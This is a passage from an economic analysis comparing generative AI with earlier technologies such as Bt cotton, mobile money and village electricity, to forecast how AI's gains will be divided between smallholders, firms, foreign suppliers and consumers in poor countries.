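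Only better data, not the procedure, could settle whether M-Pesa's new traders mostly took customers from old ones, whether village electricity pays off over decades, or whether undersea cables created jobs in Africa.

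## How closely does AI resemble the earlier technologies?

The earlier cases can guide a forecast only if AI resembles them in ways that affected who gained. Six features most affected how gains were divided: who owned the technology, what it cost to serve one more user and what that user paid, which complements the technology needed, how well it suited local conditions, whether it helped workers or replaced them, and how fast it spread. No past case matches AI on all six, so a forecaster has to use different cases for different features.

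| Feature | High-yielding seeds | Village electricity | Mobile phones | Mobile money | Bt cotton | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Public bodies | National utilities | Operators, many foreign | Operators, many foreign | Mainly one foreign firm | A few foreign firms; some open models |
| One more user | Costs little, pays cost | Costs a lot, pays part | Costs little, pays per call | Costs little, pays fees | Costs almost nothing, pays a set fee | Costs little; pays nothing or a fee |
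| Complements | Water, fertiliser | Appliances, customers | Signal, a second buyer | A phone, relatives with money | Bollworms to kill, credit | Power, internet, a device, reading |
| Local fit | Good in Asia, poor in Africa at first | Good | Good | Good | Good once bred into local plants | Uneven |
| Workers | More farm work | Disputed | Helped traders and some sellers | Work as agents | Less spraying | Helps some, replaces others |
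| Spread | Years in Asia, decades in Africa | Slow | Fast | Fast in Kenya | Fast where cheap | Very fast, but shallow |

### Ownership

AI's ownership most resembles that of Bt cotton, because a few foreign firms control the most important parts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data miss some chip owners, so the exact share is uncertain. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), these five companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Most of the other leading AI firms are American or Chinese. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

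This resemblance favours foreign suppliers, but ownership alone didn't determine their share of the gain from Bt cotton. They received from about 6% in China to 79% in Argentina, depending mostly on their prices and what else farmers could plant.

### Price, and the alternative to paying it

Like a phone company that has already built its masts, an AI developer can serve one more user at comparatively little cost. How much it can charge depends on the alternatives, mainly open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Their developers publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. The World Bank counts at least 94 companies that developed more than 250 general-purpose models between 2018 and 2024, and they released more than half of these models under some kind of open licence.

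Suppose a shopkeeper values the best closed model at 100 shillings a month and an open one at 80, and a local firm will run the open one for her for 10. The open model would leave her 70 shillings better off, so the closed model's owner can charge her at most 30. If the closed models improve until the open one seems worth only 40 to her, the limit rises to 70. Without an open model, the limit would be 100. An open model can therefore help her even if she never uses it, as ordinary cotton seed helped farmers who bought Bt seed.

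The closest past case is cotton in China, where a state-backed rival gene and copied seed kept Monsanto's share low. This resemblance favours users as long as open models stay close to the best closed ones. The World Bank reports that the price of using advanced models has fallen considerably, at least for older versions, but that the open share of newly released "notable" models has declined steadily since 2020. Developers can stop releasing open models, though they can't recall those that people have already downloaded.

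Open models also remove only part of the cost. Serving many people still takes chips and data centres, most of which are controlled by a handful of firms and countries. Smaller models avoid that cost. For example, Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, works offline on a phone.

### What a user needs first

The Kenyan families with new power lines gained little partly because they couldn't afford appliances. Many people in poor countries would need a power line, an internet signal and a suitable device before they could use a chatbot. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly half the population, have no electricity, according to an essay in Under Development, an online publication about poor countries. About 27% of the region's people use mobile broadband, 60% live within reach of it but don't use it, and 13% live beyond its reach. For the poorest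 fifth, the cheapest internet device costs about 99% of a month's income.

Poor literacy is another obstacle. In 2024, 89% of ten-year-olds in the region could not read and understand a simple text, according to the World Bank.

On this feature AI is closest to rural electrification, which suggests that people and firms that are already well equipped will benefit most. In the World Bank's survey of firms in Kenya and Nigeria, fewer than 5% used AI in 2022 and about 40% did in 2025, roughly the same share as in the United States. Better-managed and more productive firms were much more likely to adopt it. But the survey covers only formal firms with at least five employees. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. The survey therefore describes established firms much better than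 smallholders or street traders.

Developers can reduce the number of complements AI needs by delivering it through voice calls or text messages to basic phones, which the World Bank includes in what it calls "small AI". Rori, for example, teaches mathematics by text message in Ghana. That makes AI more like mobile money, which needed only a simple handset and an agent. But delivering AI this way doesn't supply what people need to act on an answer. Potato farmers in West Bengal learned the wholesale price but still had nobody else to sell to. Similarly, *Under Development* argues that a model may spot a tumour, but chemotherapy is scarce and unaffordable in many places.

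### Fit with local languages and conditions

Africa's experience of the Green Revolution is the best guide to AI, because farmers there waited about two decades for crop varieties that suited their conditions.

AI tools have failed in similar ways. The World Bank reports that in Nigeria, a medical tool developed with data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. An eye-disease screening tool rejected more than 20% of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. *Under Development* describes a skin-disease app whose developers reported an accuracy of about 70%. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis only 17% of the time, and never for fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample.

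Most of these were narrow tools, and general-purpose models have been improving quickly, so the errors may already be smaller. They arise because developers train models mostly on text and images from a few languages and countries. That cause is more persistent, because companies have little commercial reason to collect data on people who can't pay much, just as seed firms had little reason to breed cassava.

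Adapting a model is usually quicker than breeding a plant, because breeders have to wait for harvests. Developers can train an open model further on local material, which costs far less than building a new one. Southeast Asia's SEA-LION models sometimes do better in local languages than the largest global models, according to the World Bank. Lelapa AI, an African company, trained a model from scratch in five African languages.

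But local data may not exist in digital form. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh that *Under Development* cites, only 5% kept patient records digitally. Until somebody pays for local data, AI's resemblance to earlier technologies favours people who speak a major language and live in places like those represented in the training data. In most poor countries, those people are likely to be better educated and better off.

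### Helping workers and replacing them

The World Bank contrasts two groups who encountered AI at about the same time. In Kenya, a chatbot gave maize farmers advice that government advisers had previously given on occasional visits. In India, customer service workers found that AI was taking over tasks they already did, such as looking up accounts and answering routine questions. The chatbot gave the farmers something scarce, as phones did for fishermen at sea. The effect on the Indian workers is more like that of the tractor, which arrived alongside the new seeds and replaced farm labour. Landless workers in Malaysia's Muda region still gained because larger harvests and a growing local economy created other work.

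The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. *Under Development* argues that this lower share is bad news because AI raises productivity by disrupting office work, so a country where 57% of workers farm will miss the gains along with the disruption.

The World Bank estimates that AI could assist people in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, more than three times the share it could automate. The Bank also argues that extra skill is worth most where skill is scarce. If a district has one agronomist for thousands of farms, software that does part of her job could matter more there than in Iowa. But this works only if a shortage of agronomists is holding the farms back. *Under Development* cites a review of trials in which farm advice often raised farmers' knowledge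 and sometimes changed their practices. Its effects on yields and profits were inconsistent, often because farmers lacked credit or a market.

Based on this feature, smallholders who can act on advice and employers who can buy office work more cheaply are likely to gain. Office workers are the most exposed.

### Fast arrival, shallow use

The World Bank estimates that lower-income countries lagged behind rich ones by about 80 years in adopting the steam engine, 40 in adopting electricity and 20 in adopting computers and the internet. ChatGPT spread faster. Over 70% of its traffic came from the United States at its launch in November 2022, but within six months half came from middle-income countries.

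The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much faster AI spread, because the older figures measure the delay until lower-income countries used a technology widely. The World Bank attributes those figures partly to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), but that paper's own estimates measure the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, which averaged six years for the internet. ChatGPT still arrived much faster in a fairer comparison by the World Bank. The internet took six years longer to reach 3% of the population in developing countries than in rich ones, while ChatGPT took five months longer.

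Comin and Mestieri explain why poor countries can get new technologies quickly and still fall behind. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries, from spindles to the internet. When they plotted each technology's use over time, the curves had similar shapes across countries, but were shifted right where the technology came late and down where the country used less of it in the long run, after allowing for income. Delays have shrunk, most of all in poor countries, but the gap in use has widened. On average, countries outside the West used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones did. In their model, differences in arrival and use account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the West and the rest from 1820 to 2000, with differences in use driving the growth in the twentieth century.

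So far AI fits that pattern. Developing countries have more than 80% of the world's people, so if they generated half of ChatGPT's traffic, people in rich countries generated at least four times as much per person. By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The gap across whole populations was wider, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online. These figures are more than a year old and don't show what people used ChatGPT for.

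Mobile phones are the closest precedent for AI, and AI's early gains are likely to go to people like the first grain traders who owned phones. Those gains shrink if everyone else catches up, but Comin and Mestieri's history of technology adoption suggests that poor countries often don't.

### Will poor countries leapfrog?

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage, as much of Africa did when people who had never had a landline bought mobile phones. It is disputed whether AI will let poor countries leapfrog again.

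The World Bank is conditionally optimistic about AI, calling it a "historic opportunity" because expertise that takes a generation to train could reach millions of people within a decade. It advises governments to start with existing tools rather than try to build the most advanced models. It expects the largest benefits to come from then adapting those tools to local languages, laws and needs. It also wants governments to keep investing in electricity, internet access and schools. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, including only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda.

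*Under Development* predicts that poor countries will gain less from AI than rich ones. It argues that poor countries lack several complements to AI, so supplying only one achieves little and investors have little reason to try. It points out that 600 million Africans still lack electricity, which has been useful for 140 years. The paper predicts that the countries that own the models will get the largest returns while the rest import the service, but it doesn't claim that AI will make poor countries poorer in absolute terms.

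The argument about complements is strong, and the record on electricity and mobile money supports it. The argument about ownership is weaker, because it infers the owners' share of the gain from the size of their profits. Monsanto's joint venture in India earned more after its share of the gain had fallen by three-quarters. AI companies could likewise earn enormous sums worldwide while a Kenyan shopkeeper keeps most of the gain from her chatbot. The essay also contrasts AI with mobile money, saying that the gains from mobile money stayed with the people who needed them. But foreign investors already owned at least 40% of Safaricom, and now own more.

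Comin (2014), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, calls the potential for leapfrogging "over-hyped". He argues that companies find profitable uses for a new technology through experience with the previous one, so skipping a stage is rare. M-Pesa, a common counterexample, fits his account fairly well, since Kenyans were already sending one another airtime as money.

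Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, described AI in a 2020 Project Syndicate article as an "inappropriate technology" for poor countries. Companies in rich countries design it to save labour, which is expensive there, while poor countries have plenty of workers and little capital. He thinks the Green Revolution succeeded because developing countries supplied most of the intellectual leadership, even though American foundations paid for much of it, and he wants them to do the same for AI.

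The record partly supports Acemoglu, since national programmes bred most of the new crop varieties. But their breeders could start from plants that the international centres had put in the public domain, whereas anyone adapting AI today depends largely on private companies continuing to publish their models. Acemoglu was also writing before ChatGPT, and the chatbots that followed can advise farmers as well as replace clerks.

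A framework by Acemoglu and colleagues shows how optimists and pessimists could both be right. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy what already exists, so the further behind they are, the faster they can improve. Four obstacles slow the copying: weak schools and management, bad institutions, a poor match between the technology and local needs, and a lack of credit. In the long run every country grows as fast as the frontier, but countries with more obstacles stay further behind it.

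In an older and simpler model by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, a country's technology improves each year by a fraction of its distance from the frontier. Suppose that fraction is 2% and the frontier advances by 2% a year. The country settles at half the frontier level, where the distance equals its own level and it also improves by 2%. If AI speeds up the frontier to 3% a year, the country eventually grows by 3% as well, but only after falling to 40% of the frontier level, where the distance is one and a half times its own level. It would stay at half only if it copied faster, closing 3% of the distance each year, for example by adapting AI to local needs.

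### Losses and risks without a precedent

The earlier technologies rarely let customers abroad stop buying a poor country's labour. AI may let them stop buying call-centre, data-entry and back-office work, which has created many jobs in India and the Philippines.

Suppose an American company pays a Philippine call centre $2 to handle a call. The worker gets $1.20, other costs take $0.60, and the owner keeps $0.20 as profit. An AI supplier that can handle the call at a cost of $0.20 then offers to do it for $0.50. If the company accepts, it saves $1.50 and the AI supplier earns $0.30. The owner loses $0.20, and the worker loses $0.40 because another job would pay $0.80 for the same time. The net gain is $1.20 a call, but the Philippines is $0.60 worse off, even though only the American company adopted AI.

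The nearest precedent for call-centre workers facing AI is African farmers who lacked suitable seed while better harvests elsewhere pushed down the price of their crops. Many of these farmers also bought food, so lower prices made up for part of their loss. Call-centre workers have no comparable saving, because the benefit goes to companies and customers abroad.

This limits how much past shares can inform a forecast. The Bt cotton studies divided a gain between farmers and suppliers, and no average of those shares would put a whole country's share at minus 50%, as in the example. A forecaster can use them for the gain from using AI within a country, but needs a separate estimate of lost exports. Those losses could be large for the Philippines and close to zero for a country that sells few such services. The evidence on them is mixed. The World Bank cites a large freelance platform on which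 jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but also studies that find no effect or suggest that AI could increase outsourcing.

Suppliers could also cut off a whole country's access to AI from abroad. Farmers could resow high-yielding rice they had saved, whatever happened abroad, and Kenya's phone masts are in Kenya. Many AI services, however, run in foreign data centres, and the World Bank warns that the powers controlling chips, models and cloud services could limit other countries' access. Running an open model on a local computer reduces that risk, though replacing the chips may still depend on the same suppliers. The past shares come from years when farmers and phone users had access to the technology, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how likely a cut-off is or how much harm it would do.

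## Who has gained from AI in poor countries so far?

Researchers know far more about how many people in poor countries use AI than about whether it has made them better off. If a farmer harvests more from the same field after asking a chatbot about fertiliser, her productivity has risen, but her income rises only if the extra grain sells for more than the fertiliser cost. Few studies measure income, and the two best trials followed people for about half a year, compared with six years for the M-Pesa research.

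### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

The best-known income figure for smallholders comes from Telangana, a state in southern India. The World Development Report, as quoted in Telangana Today (2026), credits "an AI weather forecasting system" with net savings of as much as $560 per farmer. Results for the average farmer were more modest.

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) report the trial behind the figure in *The value of forecasts*. In May 2022 they randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. They offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start, offered farmers in another 50 insurance against a late start, and used the other 100 as a control group. They returned in November, so they followed people for one growing season.

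The monsoon's start date matters because late rains shorten the growing season. In Indian records from 1997 to 2022, a three-week delay reduced rice yields by 2–3% and cotton yields by 5–9%. The forecast came early enough for farmers to change how much land they planted and which crops they grew.

In 2022 the forecast correctly predicted an average start to the rains. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The team therefore split the farmers into thirds by when they had expected the rains, and compared each third with control farmers who had expected the same.

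| What farmers had expected | Land planted | Farm spending | Value of harvest | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | 22% less | 10% less (imprecise) | 22% less | $400 less (borderline) |
| Average monsoon | No change | No change | No change | No clear change |
| Late monsoon | 21% more | 31% more | 16% more (imprecise) | $65 less (imprecise) |

Farmers acted on the forecast, but their farm profits didn't rise. If profits in the middle third stayed flat, the average family's farm profit fell by about $155, with a wide margin of error. Burlig and colleagues blame July floods, which hit more than half of the farmers and did the most damage to those who had planted more valuable crops. Among farmers who escaped the floods, profits rose for those who had expected a late monsoon. The team hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

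Across all three groups, the clearest gain was in food consumption, which was 7% higher per person in families with the forecast, and an index of their overall well-being rose slightly. Their savings and assets also seem to have grown, but those estimates are imprecise. The $560 probably comes from the estimates of net savings (what a family has saved minus what it owes). If so, it isn't a cut in farming costs or a yearly income, and few families should expect it.

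The trial also probably did not test AI. Burlig and colleagues say the forecast, from a climate institute in Potsdam, Germany, was made with a statistical method that looks for tipping points in climate data from the preceding months. The trial is still good evidence of what farmers do with an accurate forecast, whether or not AI produces it.

### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, a project led by India's agriculture ministry combined two AI weather models and sent local monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). The Innovation Commission, a body at the University of Chicago that promotes such projects, puts the cost of sending them at less than half a cent per farmer, or under $190,000 in all. The forecasts correctly predicted a pause in the monsoon's advance, which farmers had not heard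 about from any other forecast. The state of Telangana now sends AI forecasts by WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

These figures measure reach and accuracy, not income. The Commission also cites benefits of up to $141 per farmer from randomised trials of forecasts, but that is another best case. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) describes a trial in Colombia where text messages with weather and price information cut labour costs by $103 per farmer, though the estimate is imprecise. The similar service in Maharashtra, described earlier, did not raise the prices farmers received.

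Farmers probably keep nearly all of the gain from forecasts, whatever its size. In Telangana, they offered little money for the forecast, and the researchers suspect this was partly because one buyer could tell the whole village. Suppliers can't easily charge for information that buyers can pass on, so governments and donors pay for it, as they paid for the new rice and wheat seeds.

### Farm advice by phone

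Services that answer a farmer's own questions have spread quickly, but the evidence on them is weaker. The World Bank collects the main results.

| Service | What was measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Agronomist, seven African countries | Yields and profits in the first year | Yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours | Farmers chose to join |
| Fertiliser advice for each plot, Ethiopia | Wheat yields | 38% higher | No measure of income |
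| Ama Krushi, Odisha, India | Farming practices, harvests and crop losses | Benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost | Began as a phone service and added AI later |
| Kisan e-Mitra, India | Questions answered | 2.7 million in 186 days | Covers an income-support scheme, not farming |

The most striking claim is that Virtual Agronomist's users earned 2.7 to 4.7 times as much profit as before. The World Bank itself warns that farmers who sign up may be better managers or have more access to fertiliser, so some of them would have done well without it. Good rain after they signed up would also raise their profits.

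Ama Krushi has the best evidence, because researchers tested it in a randomised trial. Its ratio of benefits to costs is high, but the gain per farmer may be small. The World Bank reports that such a service can cost as little as 15 cents a year per farmer, and at that cost the ratio implies a gain of between $1.35 and $2.25 a year. That won't lift a family out of poverty, but the service is well worth a government's money, since it now reaches more than 7 million farmers.

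Farmers will also pay only small amounts. *Try before you buy* reports on a trial in Nigeria that gave farmers a digital tool for tailored farming advice, free for two years. Farmers who had not used it would pay about $1–2 a year for different kinds of advice, and those who had used it would pay 19% to 85% more. The increase was largest for advice on soil fertility and market information, but the amounts still didn't cover the cost of the service.

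IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (November 2026) reports that farmers value digital advice more for help with selling than for help with growing. This finding is about what farmers want and doesn't show that their incomes rose. It fits the evidence on phones, where sellers got higher prices only when they gained another buyer. Most AI farm services have concentrated on growing, perhaps because software can diagnose crop problems but can't create buyers.

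A farmer may also be unable to afford what the software recommends. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a hypothetical Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, but recommends a spray that costs more than she has. It also cites an estimate that government advisers are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare. AI could narrow this gap, but farmers with more land would still find it easier to buy the spray.

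One response is to sell advice along with the things it recommends. Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company, launched an AI telephone hotline in July 2024, according to GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025). The hotline started in Yoruba, Hausa and English and needs no smartphone. According to AIKosh, an Indian government portal for AI projects, the company's advice service reached 26,000 farmers within a year, and the company combines it with credit and sales of farm inputs. This combination makes the advice easier to act on, but it gives the company a reason to recommend what it sells. Pethe has the same worry about the shops that advise many Indian farmers.

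Women may gain less than men unless services suit them. IFPRI's *Do digital agricultural tools improve women's agency and well-being?* (October 2026) finds gains in several countries where services were affordable, practical and linked to resources such as credit, but access alone was not enough.

### A business adviser that widened the gap

The best evidence on AI and small firms' income comes from Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed 640 small-business owners for five months. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the others an ordinary business guide.

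On average, the AI mentor had no detectable effect on sales and profits. But owners who were already doing well did about 15% better with it, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. According to the World Bank, the struggling owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the stronger ones kept asking until they got advice that did.

Suppose one stallholder earns 100 shillings a day and another earns 200. With the trial's effects, an 8% loss for the first and a 15% gain for the second, they would earn 92 and 230, so the second would earn two and a half times as much as the first instead of twice as much. Late adopters of new rice seeds caught up with early adopters once they planted them. In Kenya, the stallholders who lost and those who gained already had the AI mentor, so waiting would not close the gap. Better software might, if it could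 recognise when its advice didn't fit, and models have improved a great deal since the trial.

A newer trial suggests that training helps. Researchers showed start-ups from middle- and high-income countries how other firms had used AI successfully. The World Bank reports that adoption rose by 44% and revenues almost doubled. These start-ups were in an accelerator, which selects and coaches promising firms, so they were more like Kenya's stronger business owners than its struggling ones.

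### Which firms use it

In 2026 the World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. One in five had recently used an AI chatbot in their business, compared with 34% in the United States. The figure reported earlier for Kenya and Nigeria was higher, at 40%, but it covered AI in general, not just chatbots.

| Size of firm | Six developing countries | United States |
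|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% |

Larger firms use chatbots more than small firms do in both the six poor countries and the United States, but the poor countries lag most among larger firms. Their small firms are only 7 percentage points behind small American firms. Even in Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mostly by hand use some form of AI. Firms in the six countries are further behind in more advanced uses, with only 10% using AI agents or automating processes with AI, compared with 24% in the United States.

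The survey measures AI use at one point in time, not profits. It also leaves out the smallest businesses, and none of the six countries it covers is low-income.

Some incumbents use AI on their customers' behalf. Safaricom has used AI to score the creditworthiness of M-Pesa customers, targeting 18 million people who had no bank account. More lending should raise Safaricom's income, but customers don't necessarily gain from being able to borrow, and many Kenyans have already defaulted on digital loans.

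Other domestic firms sell the hardware that AI needs. The World Bank estimates that low- and middle-income countries account for about a third of the world's exports of such goods, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Low-income countries have little part in this trade, so countries like Malawi have not yet gained from it.

### Workers

AI seems to have hurt jobs less in poor countries than in rich ones. *Who Takes the Hit?*, a World Bank background paper by Huang, Liu and colleagues, compares online job advertisements in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for jobs that AI could easily do fell sharply in high-income countries. In the other countries, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

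Some groups were affected more than that average. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace. Hiring slowed more at firms with more connections abroad. In China, a study of advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found that the worst effects were on entry-level and high-wage jobs. These losses fit the earlier example of the Philippine call centre, which lost work because a customer abroad adopted AI.

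Job advertisements measure firms' demand for workers, but they don't show what anyone earns or what happened to the people who weren't hired. They also miss most work in poor countries, because few farms or market stalls advertise online. Even a small loss of jobs can matter where good jobs are scarce. In Kenya, services highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information technology, provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

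The World Bank has estimated how many jobs AI could automate or assist, based on the tasks in each job that AI could do. Its estimates imply that AI could help 3.6 jobs for each one it threatens in developing countries, compared with 1.3 in rich ones. The ratio for developing countries is encouraging, but it describes what AI could do if employers adopted it, and so far few have.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes workers in poor countries more productive. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant for customer-support staff, many of them in the Philippines, and found that output rose by 15%. Pay did not necessarily rise as much, because if the number of calls stays the same, an employer can handle them with 13% fewer people and keep the saving or pass it on to clients abroad.

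Jobs that need AI skills are growing, but mostly outside poor countries. In the first half of 2025, their share of job advertisements was more than five times higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones.

### Pupils and expectant mothers

Some of the largest measured gains went to users of education and health services, who count as consumers. In a randomised trial in Ghana, Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, raised pupils' scores by about as much as an extra year of school. Rori costs about $5 per pupil to run. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women who used PROMPTS, a service that answers questions about pregnancy, learned more and sought care more often. More than 3 million women have now enrolled in PROMPTS.

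Neither trial measured income. Better maths may raise a child's earnings in ten years, if there are jobs that pay more for maths skills, and safer births are valuable even if they don't raise earnings.

### What foreign suppliers earn

None of these studies measures how users in poor countries and foreign suppliers split the gain from AI. An estimate like those for Bt cotton needs data on what the same people gained and what they paid. Trials usually provide the AI tool for free, so they can measure a gain but not a price. The World Bank argues that only a few firms are capturing the value of AI, but its evidence covers which countries produce the hardware and software, not how buyers and sellers split the gain from each sale.

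Some of the money spent on these services goes to foreign technology firms. Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company, runs its advice service for farmers on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so part of what it spends goes to an American company. Rori also runs on a large model in the cloud, and the foreign firms that supply it can receive at most the $5 per pupil that the service costs. PROMPTS runs an open model, adapted to Swahili, on its own server, so it pays the model's developer nothing per question.

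A service's cost also limits the share of the gain its suppliers can receive. Ama Krushi's benefits are worth nine times its cost, so everyone paid to provide it received at most a ninth of the gain, or 11%. This limit applies only to cheap services that governments and charities provide for others. A Kenyan firm that pays for a chatbot subscription could be giving up a much larger share of its gain, or a smaller one.

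Suppliers' total income from poor countries depends on how many people there use AI. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, measured use of Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, the American company Anthropic. They divided each country's share of a sample of one million conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

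On an index of Claude use per working-age person, Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Working-age Singaporeans therefore used Claude about 23 times as much per person as working-age Nigerians. In India more than half of the use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that software developers got much of the benefit. The data cover only Claude in August 2025, so use of ChatGPT or Gemini could be spread differently.

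In the same report, Appel and colleagues found only weak sensitivity to price among businesses that build Claude into their own software, and the most common tasks tended to cost more than the rarer ones. This suggests that suppliers could raise prices and these customers would keep buying. But these customers are probably mostly firms in rich countries, and a Nigerian farmer who values a year of advice at $2 would stop paying much sooner.

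## What forecast for AI does the record support?

Trials of AI in poor countries are too few and too short to support a forecast by themselves. The five earlier technologies have longer records, and a forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence in four steps: mark who gained in each past case, turn the marks into probabilities, adjust them for how closely each technology resembles AI, and write forecasts that someone can check later. Several inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

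### Five cases, four groups

In the table, "gained" means most of the group ended up better off, and "mixed" means some members gained while others gained nothing or lost. Evidence ratings are in brackets. The smallholder column covers farm earnings only.

| Technology | Smallholders | Incumbents | Foreign suppliers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-yielding varieties | Mixed (moderate) | Gained (moderate) | No measurable gain on seed (strong) | Gained (strong) |
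| Village electricity | No measurable gain (moderate) | Mixed (weak) | Not measured | Gained a little (strong) |
| Phones and internet | Mixed (strong) | Mixed (weak) | Gained (moderate) | Gained (strong) |
| Mobile money | No measurable gain (weak) | Gained (weak) | Gained (strong) | Gained (strong) |
| Patented cotton seed | Gained (moderate) | Gained (moderate) | Gained (strong) | Mixed (weak) |

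Some of these marks are debatable. Electricity consumers are marked "gained" because they got light for very little money, while taxpayers and donors paid for the lines. Someone who requires a rise in living standards would mark them "no measurable gain". No study measured what foreign suppliers earned from electrification, so the count for suppliers excludes it.

No cell in the table is marked "lost", although many people did lose, such as African farmers without suitable seed and traders who had been a village's only buyer. Their losses don't show because they belonged to larger groups that did better. The table also has no column for employees, so a Philippine call-centre worker who loses her job to AI would not appear in it.

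### From counts to probabilities

Consumers gained in four cases out of five. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%, that they will gain from the next technology.

The rule averages over possible rates. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before there is any evidence. After four gains and one failure, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to p⁴ × (1 − p). A rate of 80% is only about 2.6 times as plausible as a rate of 50%. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 36% to 96%.

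| Group | Clear gains | Probability of a gain (95% range) | Probability if "mixed" counts as a gain (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallholders | 1 of 5 | 29% (4–64%) | 57% (22–88%) |
| Incumbents | 3 of 5 | 57% (22–88%) | 86% (54–100%) |
| Foreign suppliers | 3 of 4 | 67% (28–95%) | 67% (28–95%) |
| Consumers | 4 of 5 | 71% (36–96%) | 86% (54–100%) |

Five cases provide little evidence for a forecast. The ranges for smallholders and consumers overlap even on the strict count, where the two groups are furthest apart. The forecast also depends as much on the definition of a gain as on the history, since counting "mixed" as a gain doubles the smallholders' probability. A forecaster would need around 80 independent technologies to narrow the consumers' range to about ten percentage points either side.

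### Why better studies would barely narrow the range

The counts don't measure how much each group gained. Forecasting an amount requires deciding how much weight to give each case and how much to give the average of all the cases. Partial pooling is a compromise between treating the cases as unrelated and assuming that they all measure the same thing. It moves each estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the estimate is imprecise or the true effects seem similar.

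The economist Rachael Meager (2019) applied this method to seven randomised trials of microcredit, each in a different country, in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*. She estimated that about 60% of the variation between their results was due to chance. The average effect on household businesses and spending was small and possibly negligible. Because the true effects were fairly similar, a lender in an eighth country could learn a good deal from these seven trials.

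The division of gains looks much less uniform. The owners of the Bt cotton gene and their partners received 79% of the gain in Argentina, 33% in South Africa, about 25% in India before the price caps, 14% in Mexico over two seasons and 6% in China. The average is 31%, and the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is 28.5 points. If each study has a standard error of 10 points, study error explains only 12% of the variance (10² ÷ 28.5²). Partial pooling, which moves each estimate toward the average to allow for study error, would therefore raise China's share only from 6% to 9%.

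The error in a forecast for a sixth country comes from the true spread between countries and from uncertainty about the five-country average. The first has a variance of 28.5² − 10² = 714, and the second has a variance of 28.5² ÷ 5 = 163. Together they give a typical error of √877, or 29.6 points. If all five studies had been perfect and the countries had differed just as much, the typical error would have been 29.3 points. With ten imperfect studies instead of five, it would be about 28 points.

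The plausible share for a sixth country adopting the same seed runs from almost nothing to about 90%. Almost all of that width comes from differences between countries, so more careful fieldwork would barely narrow it. AI is a different technology, so its range should be at least as wide.

### Weighting the cases by resemblance to AI

Forecasters can narrow their estimates by giving more weight to the cases that most resemble AI. But AI resembles patented cotton seed in how it is owned and electricity in its need for complements, so two forecasters could reasonably choose different weights.

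A forecaster who thinks ownership matters most might give cotton seed a weight of 2, phones and mobile money 1 each, and high-yielding varieties and electricity half each. One who thinks complements and local fit matter most might give electricity 2, high-yielding varieties 1.5, and the other three half each. Both sets of weights add up to 5. A clear gain scores 1 and a mixed result scores a half. Under Laplace's rule, the probability is the weighted score plus 1, divided by the total weight plus 2. With the ownership weights, smallholders score 2 × 1 for cotton, 1 × ½ for phones and ½ × ½ for high-yielding varieties, a total of 2.75. The probability is (2.75 + 1)/7, or 54%.

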